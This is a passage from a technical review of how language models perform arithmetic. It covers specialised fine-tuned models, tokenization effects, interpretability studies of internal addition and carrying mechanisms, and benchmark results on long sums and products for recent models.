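Specialised training can also help a small language model compete with a much larger one. In *Goat*, Liu and Low (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about a million computer-generated arithmetic problems. With no solved examples in its prompt, the resulting model matched or beat Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on the BIG-bench arithmetic test, even though PaLM was given solved examples.

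Goat added and subtracted numbers of up to 16 digits almost perfectly without written working. It could not learn to multiply or divide long numbers directly, so Liu and Low trained it to break those problems into easier ones. For 397 × 4429, Goat multiplies 4429 by 300, 90 and 7, then adds the results two at a time. Even for two-digit multiplication, direct training took nearly ten passes through a complete set of problems to reach about 90% accuracy, while training with written working reached comparable accuracy in one pass.

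Liu and Low credit LLaMA's single-digit tokens for most of Goat's success. They found that BLOOM, OPT, GPT-NeoX and Pythia could not match LLaMA after training on the same problems. But those models also differ from LLaMA in other ways, and when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on addition, it did about as well with three-digit tokens as with single-digit ones. Their three-digit tokens split numbers regularly from the right, however, so irregular splitting could still explain some of Goat's advantage.

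MathGLM, another specialised model from 2023, had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 50 million arithmetic records with step-by-step calculations. *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* claimed that it reached almost 100% accuracy on multi-digit arithmetic. In *Math is hard*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) argued that the paper's own results contradicted its title. He wrote that multiplication gives "no partial credit for coming close", and pointed out that the model got 85.16% of five-digit multiplications right, while any pocket calculator would get them all right.

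MathGLM did far better than ChatGPT, which scored 5.43%, but it still got about one product in seven wrong, which falls short of the standard that exact tasks require. Model size made little difference here. A version with 500 million parameters scored 83.45%, and a fourfold increase in size added only 1.7 percentage points.

Marcus also argued that MathGLM had never learned a real method, because its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. But a model that used the correct method and made occasional slips would show the same pattern. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 products of digits, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100. If the model got each product right 99.5% of the time, it would solve at most 88% of the shorter problems and 61% of the longer ones. His broader claim that language models never learn such procedures from data also looks too strong after the Abacus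 results on addition. He has a better case on multiplication, since even the models with Abacus embeddings were near-perfect only at lengths they had trained on.

*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (Lumbantobing and Situngkir, June 2026) describes an 86-million-parameter model trained from scratch on GASING, an Indonesian method of teaching arithmetic from left to right. To add 147 and 255, a pupil first adds the hundreds (1 + 2 = 3) and the tens (4 + 5 = 9), giving 39. The units add up to 12, so the pupil adds the carried 1 to 39 to get 40, then writes 2 after it, giving 402. The written working therefore follows the order in which a language model produces text.

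The model trained on 90,000 examples in Indonesian, worked by the GASING method, covering addition, subtraction, multiplication and division of numbers with up to three digits. These were less than 5% of the possible problems. It got over 80% of 10,000 other problems right, more than several larger general models did. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the larger models hadn't had the same training. It also doesn't show that GASING works better than ordinary long addition. Testing that would require training a matching model on the conventional steps.

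During training, the model's accuracy rose from under 10% to about 60% while its loss was falling more slowly than before. By then, the model had already learned the order of the steps but still made many mistakes in the small calculations within them. As with NanoGPT, accuracy rose abruptly without any change in model size, but here the loss curve gave little indication that it would.

### Whether size still makes a difference

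The small models show that high accuracy on a narrow task doesn't require a large model. The same experiments suggest that size still matters, but that its effect depends on the training format. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* tests this directly on three GPT-3 models, from smallest to largest Ada, Curie and Davinci. Each had extra training on 1,000 examples in one format.

| Task and format | Ada | Curie | Davinci |
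|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, usual format | 0.3% | 1.4% | 34% |
| Addition, reversed answer | 6.3% | 12.3% | 80.9% |
| Addition, detailed working | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Subtraction, usual format | 3.7% | 24.1% | 84.8% |
| Subtraction, reversed answer | 2.6% | 6% | 66.0% |
| Subtraction, detailed working | 81.5% | 92.5% | 99.5% |

The effect of model size on addition depended on the format. In the usual format, only the largest of the three models made much progress. With detailed working, all three were nearly perfect, so the larger models had no advantage. On subtraction, the larger models did better even with detailed working.

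The table also shows why results from models trained from scratch may not carry over to general-purpose models. Reversing the digits of the answers helped NanoGPT greatly but reduced Davinci's accuracy on subtraction from 84.8% to 66.0%. The researchers suggest that Davinci had to unlearn the usual order it had seen throughout pretraining.

A general model also has to learn arithmetic from sums in many formats, scattered through text on other subjects, whereas Goat and NanoGPT were trained on thousands of problems laid out in the same way. The researchers came a little closer to these conditions by mixing sums with Shakespeare's plays. An 85-million-parameter model then did better than the 10.6-million-parameter one, with or without written working. But two small models and about a million tokens of Shakespeare are too little evidence to predict how accuracy will grow in a model with billions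 of parameters.

These experiments are useful for forecasting mainly because they show what must stay constant. A curve fitted to one model family could fail for the next if the developer changes how numbers are split into tokens or adds worked examples, even if parameter counts follow the expected pattern. Singh and Strouse propose training the same model design on the same text with different ways of splitting numbers. Doing this at several sizes would show whether larger general models overcome poor tokenization. The comparison would be expensive. It would also be hard to make fair, because three-digit tokens fit more numbers into the same token count, so a model trained with them would see more arithmetic than one trained on an equal number of shorter tokens.

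## How models compute sums internally, and why wrong answers are often close

When a model answers a sum directly, it computes intermediate values, called activations, between reading the question and writing the answer. Researchers can record these in any model whose parameters are public. They can then train a probe, a small program that reads a quantity such as the total from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations and check whether the answer changes as expected. These experiments suggest that models combine a rough estimate of the answer with more exact information about its digits, so when one of these is wrong, the answer is often still close. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

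### A rough sense of value

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained linear probes on Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral-7B, using 9,000 additions of numbers with 2 to 10 digits. Each probe multiplied every activation by a fixed weight and added up the results. The probes' estimates correlated strongly with the numbers in the question and with the totals the models then gave. But in every layer, fewer than half the estimates were within 1% of the true value, and more flexible probes did no better. Mistral-7B still got most four-digit additions exactly right, so it must also have had more precise information than these estimates of overall size.

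Interventions on Mistral-7B support this. Shifting its activations in the direction the probe linked to larger totals increased the answer 73% of the time. This test was lenient because any increase counted as a success, even one from 6455 to 12515. In a more precise intervention on 5678 + 1234, the researchers replaced the activations for the 6 in 5678 with those for a 9. The model answered 7212 instead of 6912, as if the first number were 5978, so it was also using individual digits.

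A much smaller model also appeared to work with values. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a 701,000-parameter model to add and multiply binary numbers below 128. When they withheld a block of problems with similar values from training, the model got about 94% of those problems right. When they withheld the same number of problems with similar digits but widely scattered values, it got all the additions and 97.5% of the multiplications right. We would expect this difference if the model first estimated a value and then converted it into digits, because estimates are least reliable in a range with no examples.

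### Slow waves for size, fast waves for remainders

A model can add two numbers by combining an estimate of the total with information about its last digit. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, does this. They fine-tuned it to add two numbers up to 260, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. They then converted the activations at each of its 48 layers into a score for every possible answer. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-scoring answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

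Fourier analysis breaks a pattern of scores into waves. A wave with a period of 2 can raise the scores of all even numbers, and a wave with a period of 10 can raise the scores of 98, 108, 118 and every other number ending in 8. A wave with a period of 520 has a single broad peak over the whole range. For 15 + 93, the waves with long periods raised the scores of numbers near 108. The waves with short periods, mostly about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raised the scores of numbers with the right remainder after division, such as even numbers or numbers ending in 8. The sum of the five strongest waves had its highest peak at 108.

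To test whether the model used these waves, the researchers filtered them out of its attention operations, its MLPs (the small networks that follow attention in each layer), or both. The table shows the model's accuracy after each change.

| Waves removed | From both | From attention only | From MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5.9% | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| Fast | 27.1% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

The MLPs therefore did most of the estimating, while attention was more important for the remainders. The errors fitted this explanation. Removing the slow waves from the MLPs gave answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. When the fast waves were removed from attention, the last digit was wrong but the answers were off by less than 6.

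This is strong evidence about one model trained for one narrow task. The researchers found similar waves in two models without such training, GPT-J and Phi-2. Of their wrong answers, 93% of GPT-J's and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10. Every wrong answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was also off by a multiple of 10, but the researchers couldn't examine those models' activations. The errors alone are weak evidence of waves, because any method that gets only the tens digit wrong also produces an error that is a multiple of 10.

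### Numbers as points on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a more specific account after studying GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning them. They gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, a model represents a number *a* by its value and its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The coordinates on each circle are cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T), where T is the circle's period. Plotting one circle against the value gives a helix.

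Addition then works like turning the hand of a clock. To add 27 and 58, the model starts at 7 on the ten-number circle and moves forward 8 places, passing 0 and stopping at 5. On the hundred-number circle, it moves from 27 to 85. The first circle gives the last digit exactly, and the second gives the approximate size of the total.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They ran GPT-J on a sum, replaced the activations for its first number with those for a different number, and measured how much the score rose for the answer that the new number would give. The actual activations raised it by 8.34 on average. A nine-component helix fitted to them raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for nine components chosen by a standard statistical method and 3.09 for a polynomial. Removing the helix from the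 activations impaired the model's addition about as much as removing the number's whole representation.

In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 mostly brings the two numbers' helices together, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the total, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities to turn the two helices into one, but they could not isolate the calculation. The evidence for a helix of the total is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. It got 98.0% of sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia.

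The circles may help because an estimate of size is too imprecise to identify one number among a hundred. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 99, and it explained 99.7% of the variation. But adding positions along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums with totals up to 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

GPT-J's errors also fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common in sums that needed a carry, which suggests that missed carries don't explain them. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the last stage, where the scores for possible answers rise and fall every ten numbers, so answers 10 away from the right one also score highly.

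*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published. When the model added 36 and 59, one path computed the approximate total while another worked out the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two results gave 95.

### Many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues doubt that models follow a single procedure like the clock, and argue that models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules that each favour some answers. They studied Llama 3 8B in most detail and report similar results for Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They tested addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using numbers small enough to be single tokens.

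Researchers used activation patching to identify the parts of Llama 3 8B that mattered most for arithmetic. In the MLPs of the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons (individual MLP units) per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers when the researchers replaced the other neurons' activations with averages. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were not important for any other.

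Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, so for 226 − 68 = 158 it slightly raised the scores of numbers in that range. If another neuron favoured numbers ending in 8, the two together would favour 158, 168 and 178, and other neurons would have to raise 158 above the other two. If their effect was too weak, the model would give an answer that was off by 10 or 20.

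The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. But they chose the types after looking at the neurons, and they counted a match when the expected and actual patterns overlapped by more than 60%, so the figure doesn't mean the rules describe those neurons precisely.

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that favours results from 150 to 180 helps determine the result's approximate size, much as a slow wave does, and one that favours a particular last digit acts like a fast wave. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features exist but consider them part of a more complex mechanism. The disagreement is over whether the parts form one organised calculation. A collection of rules might carry out the unexplained step in the clock account, but rules that together cover every range and remainder could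 be hard to distinguish from an algorithm. The answer may also vary between models. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the important neurons in Llama 3 8B behave unlike those they found in GPT-J.

### Why noise near a whole number causes an error of one

Numbers that fit into a single token can't show how a model carries from one token to the next. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied carrying in Qwen3-4B, which treats each digit as a token. They gave it 10,000 additions of three 10-digit numbers and told it to write only the answer. They explain its mistakes with a "noisy quantization model", in which Qwen3-4B estimates the amount arriving from the columns to the right as a continuous quantity, then rounds it down to a whole-number carry.

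They call this quantity the carry potential. For a given column, it is the digit total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the one after that divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the answer, 651, begins with 6.

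If the model's estimate is slightly off, at 1.45 or 1.57, the carry is still 1 and the answer is unaffected. In 167 + 366 + 166 = 699, however, the tens digits add up to 18 and the units digits to 19, so the carry potential is 1.99. An estimate 0.02 too high gives 2.01, which rounds down to 2, and the model writes 7 instead of 6 as the hundreds digit. An estimate slightly below a true value of 2.00 causes the opposite mistake. When a small error in the estimate changes the carry, the digit is therefore off by exactly one.

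Wen and colleagues treat the errors in the estimate as normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of the carry potential, the probability of a wrong carry is Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ), where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. They estimated σ at about 0.05 for Qwen3-4B. At that noise level, a wrong carry is practically impossible when the carry potential is 1.51, but its probability is about 2% at 1.90, 21% at 1.96 and 42% at 1.99.

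The fractional part is the rest of the correct answer with a decimal point in front, such as 0.51 for 651 and 0.99 for 699. The risky digits are therefore those followed by a run of 9s or 0s. This also explains how an answer with several wrong digits can be very close to the right one. In one example from the study, the correct total was 1,315,288,899,060 and the model answered 1,315,289,000,060. It wrote 9 instead of 8 in the millions column and continued with zeros, so the answer was 101,000 too high, an error of less than one part in ten million.

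As predicted, errors peaked when the carry potential was close to a whole number and almost disappeared halfway between whole numbers. At one digit position that the researchers examined closely, 93% of the wrong digits were off by one. The researchers trained probes to read the column totals and the carry potential, then used these readings to correct the model's answers. They got 96.0% of digits right with column totals from a probe and the true carry, but 90.5% with the true column totals and the carry from a probe, so the carry readings were the less accurate of the two.

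The researchers also tested whether the model uses the carry potential by pushing its activations towards a higher or lower carry. In four examples, digits near a boundary changed after a smaller push than digits far from one, which is further evidence that it does. But when they used probes to correct the model's mistakes, the share of completely correct answers rose only from 28.1% to 32.4%, so much of the information needed for a right answer was evidently missing or hard to recover.

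The fitted noise also seems too small to account for all of Qwen3-4B's mistakes. If the fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a σ of 0.05 implies an average error rate of about 4% per digit. Most of these totals have eleven digits, ten of which depend on a carry, so about two-thirds of the answers should have been right. This calculation assumes the same noise in every column, but the researchers found that the first and last columns behave differently. Still, the gap between two-thirds and 28% suggests that the model also makes other kinds of mistakes, or that some columns have more noise.

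Noise rose from 0.05 when adding three numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, the formula gives an error rate of about 5% even when the carry potential is halfway between two whole numbers, where errors are least likely.

### Multiplication follows a different pattern

Long multiplication ends with an addition, so carry noise might also explain mistakes in products. In October 2026, Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested this in *Close enough?* by giving five small models 16,991 problems, ranging from products of single digits to three-digit numbers multiplied by four-digit ones. The models had to complete an expression ending in an equals sign, with no room for written working.

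Many wrong answers were close. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of the products right, and its wrong answers had a mean relative error (the mistake divided by the correct value) of 1.1%. Noise near whole numbers did not explain these errors. On products of two-digit numbers, the noisy quantization formula fitted this model's error rates worse than a flat line would (R² = −1.74). Errors occurred across the whole range of carry potentials.

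Bolton and colleagues suggest that the many intermediate products obscure any such pattern. When a model adds three numbers, the carry potential is always below 3, but in 99 × 99 the tens column receives 81 + 81 = 162, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is about 17. Accuracy still generally fell as problems required more carries.

Qwen3.5-2B's mistakes followed a different pattern. In 92.7% of the 3,542 cases where it got the tens digit wrong, it replaced an even digit with another even digit or an odd digit with another odd one. Random wrong digits would do this 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one.

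| Model | Products right | Wrong tens digits with the correct parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

A fast wave with a period of 2 would preserve parity in this way. An error of two in the tens digit changes a product near 3,000 by only 20, or 0.7%. However, Bolton and colleagues looked only at the answers, so the link to internal waves is a hypothesis. The Llama and Gemma models showed no sign of the pattern, possibly because they were guessing on many problems. In Qwen3.5-2B's longest products, errors of one replaced this pattern, making up 64% of the mistakes in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column. This is closer to what happens in addition.

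### Why the middle digits fail

A wrong product can also be close to the correct one because the model gets the first digits right. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,480 to 64,800 multiplications of numbers with three to five digits. The first and last digits were right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. More training examples did not remove the pattern.

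Deng and colleagues' explanation is that the outer digits depend on less information. In 27 × 38 = 1026, the last digit follows from 7 × 8 = 56 alone. The first digit depends mainly on the leading digits of the two numbers, but other digits can change it. In 93 × 47, for example, the leading digits alone give 90 × 40 = 3600, but the product is 4371. A middle digit depends on many pairs of digits and the carries they produce. The researchers measured how often each digit of the answer could be calculated correctly from only some of the digits, and found that accuracy was highest where a few digits were enough.

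They conclude that models learn shortcuts rather than the method of multiplication. The pattern supports this for the models they trained, but those models could also be attempting the full calculation and failing where it is hardest. Bai and colleagues' small transformer had the same trouble until it learned to predict running sums.

ChatGPT's wrong answer to a multiplication problem in MATH 401 follows the same pattern. It gave 1,551,402,068 instead of 1,553,305,468, with the first three digits and the last two correct. In a ten-digit product, even the largest possible error in the fifth digit from the right changes the value by less than 0.01%, so a model can get all the middle digits wrong and still have a tiny relative error.

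### What changes with size

Larger models might estimate more precisely, use additional rules or use a different method. Kantamneni and Tegmark raise the last possibility as a reason not to assume that every model uses the clock method. Few of these experiments compare models of different sizes from one family, and those that do give mixed results.

Zhu and colleagues found that probes read numbers no more accurately from Llama-2 13B than from Llama-2 7B. The probes were more accurate on Mistral-7B, which is about the same size as Llama-2 7B but belongs to a different family. Some of the gain in arithmetic accuracy that comes with size must therefore come from something other than clearer internal representations of numbers, or appear only over a wider range of sizes. Nikankin and colleagues report similar rules in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, which is nearly nine times as large. But they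 located the relevant parts of each model using only problems it answered correctly, so the results are a poor guide to why the larger model might fail less often.

Wen and colleagues' results for two Qwen3 models come closer to measuring an effect of size. The 8-billion-parameter model got 56.3% of its totals completely right when adding 12-digit numbers, while the 4-billion one got 28.1% with 10-digit numbers. The estimated noise was about 0.05 for both. The researchers infer that the larger model is more precise, since the smaller one would probably have been noisier on the longer numbers. That is plausible, but they didn't test both models on the same task. The rough calculation that predicts two-thirds of answers right for the smaller model predicts about 61% for the larger one, close to its actual score. On these figures, the larger model's advantage came mostly from avoiding mistakes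 that the estimated noise doesn't explain.

When Bolton and colleagues tested two Qwen3.5 models on multiplication, the smaller was more accurate overall, but the larger preserved parity much more often. A model can evidently represent one property of a number better without getting more answers right.

What a model learns about numbers in pretraining can also matter more than its size. When Zhou, Fu and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on their addition problems without pretraining, it developed no fast waves and reached only 94.4% accuracy, with frequent off-by-one errors. GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, reached 54.0% under the same conditions. But when they gave the small model number representations from a pretrained model, it got every test sum right in all five training runs. The experiment covered only numbers up to 260, but in it, giving the small model better representations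 raised accuracy further than using a model twelve times larger did.

If noise in the carry limits a large model's accuracy, the noisy quantization formula implies that σ would have to fall to about 0.0013, roughly a fortieth of the value for Qwen3-4B, for the model to get 99% of totals with ten carried digits completely right. Wen and colleagues leave the question of how the noise scales to later work, so their model can explain why an answer is off by one but can't predict how large a language model must be to avoid the mistake.

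## Tests of recent models with direct answers, written working and calculators

Commercial models make some of the same carrying mistakes as small open models, and others that put the answer far from the correct total. In February 2026, Bie and colleagues at Google tested seven systems on sums of up to 100 digits. The six that couldn't run code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. By October, three leading models made no mistakes adding 100-digit numbers in a smaller test that let them reason before answering. We can't attribute this improvement to model size, because the newer models also had different training and far more room for written working.

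### Sums of up to 100 digits

Bie and colleagues gave each system 10,000 random sums of two equally long numbers, 100 for each length from 1 to 100 digits. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code execution. Only Gemma has a published parameter count.

The grading was lenient, since a reply with the correct total was marked right even if it also gave a wrong one. Even so, accuracy fell well below 100% for all six systems without code as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits. GPT-5 stayed at roughly 70% or above throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, but it still made a few mistakes.

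Some models did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones. Chance explains part of this, since with only 100 sums per length, a score of 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. But GPT-5 was more accurate whenever the length was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits a 60-digit number into 20 equal tokens, while a 61-digit number has a single digit left over at the end. These leftover tokens seem to have lowered accuracy, even though the two numbers in each sum were the same length and so split in the same places.

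### Misaligned numbers and missed carries

Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds digits from the wrong columns. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left is adding 5,555,550 and 123,456, so its answer will begin like 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the total produced by shifting one of the numbers by up to ten places. They required only six because later digits are often wrong too. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

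A close-carry error occurs next to a column that adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry it receives. In 147 + 255, the tens column reaches 10 once the carry from the units arrives. A model that misses the resulting carry starts its answer with 3 instead of 4. In 10 + 19 = 29, the units add up to 9, so a model that answers thirty-something has carried when it shouldn't. Noisy quantization would also predict mistakes in these cases. The researchers checked only the first wrong digit from the left, so an answer in this category may contain other errors further right.

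| Model | Share of wrong answers that fit either description |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% |

These percentages are shares of each model's mistakes, not error rates. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close-carry errors, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's came from misaligning the numbers. Across all models, 9,347 wrong answers fitted only the close-carry description, 8,081 fitted only misalignment, and 543 fitted both. Some of the rest were runaway answers, at least 50% longer than the correct total and sometimes thousands of digits long.

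Wrong answers tend to be nearly right, but misalignment is a large exception. In the example above, the misaligned total is more than eight times too large, so it is useless as an estimate. It is also easier to catch than a close-carry error, because checking the number of digits is often enough.

The size of the shift also suggests that tokenization is involved. GPT-4o uses three-digit tokens and Claude Opus 4.1 appears to as well, and both most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini models and Gemma, which treat each digit as a token, usually shifted it by one. But models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help a model align digits correctly, and that leftover tokens of one or two digits undo some of the benefit.

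### An independent chance of failure at each close carry

About one in five columns of a random sum is a close carry. Suppose a model gets all the other columns right and fails at each close carry independently with probability p. Its chance of getting a sum with n close carries right is then (1 − p)^n. This has the same form as the formula for an answer of L tokens, but n counts only the close carries.

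| Digits in each number | Close carries, n | Accuracy if p = 1% | Accuracy if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 96% | 81% |
| 75 | 15 | 86% | 46% |
| 100 | 20 | 82% | 36% |

Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, leaving out wrong answers of other kinds. They set p for each model so that the formula reproduced its overall error rate, so the agreement on overall accuracy is not evidence for the formula. The evidence comes from where the first mistake fell. If failures are independent, a model should get exactly i close carries right before its first mistake with probability p(1 − p)^i.

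The positions often matched this prediction, most closely for Gemma 3 27B. Several models failed less often than expected at the close carry nearest the units. GPT-5 made too few of these mistakes to test the formula well. The researchers didn't use a p fitted to one length to predict accuracy at another, as a forecaster would need to.

Such a prediction could fail if accuracy doesn't depend on carries in a simple way. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that accuracy generally fell as numbers got longer but, among numbers of the same length, did not fall steadily as carries ran through more columns. This is only weak evidence against the formula, because a longer run of carries doesn't always contain more close ones. In 666 + 666, for example, every column produces a carry, but the column totals are 12, 13 and 13, so none is close.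 Misalignment also complicates the prediction, because one wrong shift can ruin an answer however few carries the sum contains.

### Whether larger models would solve the problem

Bie and colleagues report that bigger models generally did better, but they conclude from the mistakes all the models made that "scaling alone is not likely to solve the problem". Their results are weak evidence for that conclusion because the study has no series of models with known sizes. Its closest comparison is between two Gemini product tiers.

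Size may still be helping even though every model fails on long numbers. If growth cut p from 1% to 0.1%, accuracy on 100-digit sums would rise from 82% to 98%, and the model would still fail on long enough numbers. The argument that size has stopped helping is stronger for misalignment, because adding parameters doesn't change how a model splits numbers into tokens. But a larger model might learn to cope with awkward tokens, as Singh and Strouse suggested for GPT-4.

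The prompt is also a problem because it asked for only the answer. Bie and colleagues describe some of the systems as reasoning models but don't report how much each one reasoned before replying. Their results therefore provide little evidence of what the same models could do if they had to write out their working.

Newer models did much better when they could reason before answering. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) compared ten language models on 31 October 2026, using 20 problems at each of 11 lengths. The problems were sums of two numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of two numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The models in the table ran with reasoning on, at a high setting where they had one, and could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. Mohsenvand lists no calculator among the settings.

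| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits (of 60) | Sums of 300 digits (of 20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (of 20) | Products (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 54 | 7 | 0 | 107 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 | 6 | 0 | 93 |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 | 4 | 0 | 98 |
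| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The top three models made no mistakes on sums of up to 100 digits, the range in which the systems of 2024 and 2025 had struggled. They also got every product right, including products of two 20-digit numbers. The claim that language models can't do long arithmetic without a calculator is therefore out of date. But perfect scores on samples this small don't rule out occasional errors. A model that got one sum in 20 wrong would have about a 5% chance of getting 60 out of 60.

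GPT-6.1 Sol made three mistakes on 40 longer sums that together contained about 5,200 close carries. If all three happened at close carries, it failed at about one in 1,700 of them and would get about 99% of 100-digit sums right. This estimate is rough, because some wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the correct total in as many as 637 digits, which suggests that they contained more than a missed carry. Both models presented their wrong totals in the same form as their right ones, so a user would have had no warning.

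Within the Qwen3.5 family, the 27-billion-parameter model solved 121 of the 220 problems and the 0.8-billion one solved 3. The larger model did better partly because it finished within the token limit more often. The smaller model ran out of tokens on all 217 problems it failed, and the larger one on 93 of its 99. With reasoning turned off and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the smaller model solved 23, so the instruction to reason had made it worse. Parameter count was a poor guide to performance across families. Gemma 4 31B beat gpt-oss-120b, which has nearly four times as many parameters.

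An informal test shows similar progress on multiplication. In May 2025, *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) tested 67 models on seven multiplication problems, five times each. None was marked correct on the hardest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 attempts right. But the first test's answer key for the hardest problem was wrong because JavaScript had rounded the product. Some of the older models may therefore have been right, and sanand0 did not retest them.

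### Multiplication as text, pictures and speech

Multiplication scores depend heavily on how many digits the numbers have, so a single average can hide most of what a model can do. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, April 2026) measured difficulty by "arithmetic load", the total number of digits in the two numbers multiplied by the number of those digits that aren't zero. For 47 × 36, the load is 4 × 4 = 16. If neither number contains a zero, the load is 36 for two three-digit numbers, 64 for two four-digit numbers and 100 for two five-digit numbers.

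For each model they fitted an S-shaped curve relating load to the probability of a correct answer. Putting those three loads into the curves for typed numerals gives these estimates:

| Model | Three digits × three digits | Four digits × four digits | Five digits × five digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 86% | 18% | under 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | under 1% |
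| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 21% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% |

The two Qwen models offer the best evidence about size. The larger one has about eight times as many parameters in total, and its estimated accuracy on four-digit products is four times as high, but it still gets more than 90% of five-digit products wrong. The load at which accuracy drops to 50% is higher for the larger model by the equivalent of less than one digit per number. These estimates come from curves that fit the data imperfectly, especially for the larger Qwen model. But the 18% estimated for GPT-4o on four-digit products is close to the 21.5% that Feng and colleagues measured.

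Balter and colleagues suggest that mistakes may occur independently at each small operation, much as Bie and colleagues do for close carries, but the fitted curves fall too steeply for that. If Qwen3-VL-235B had the same chance of failing at every operation, its 72% accuracy on four-digit products would imply about 83% on three-digit products and 60% on five-digit ones, rather than 97% and 8%. Part of the difference may come from the choice of curve, but each operation seems to become harder as the numbers grow. This makes sense for multiplication because longer numbers put more digit products into the middle columns and produce larger carries.

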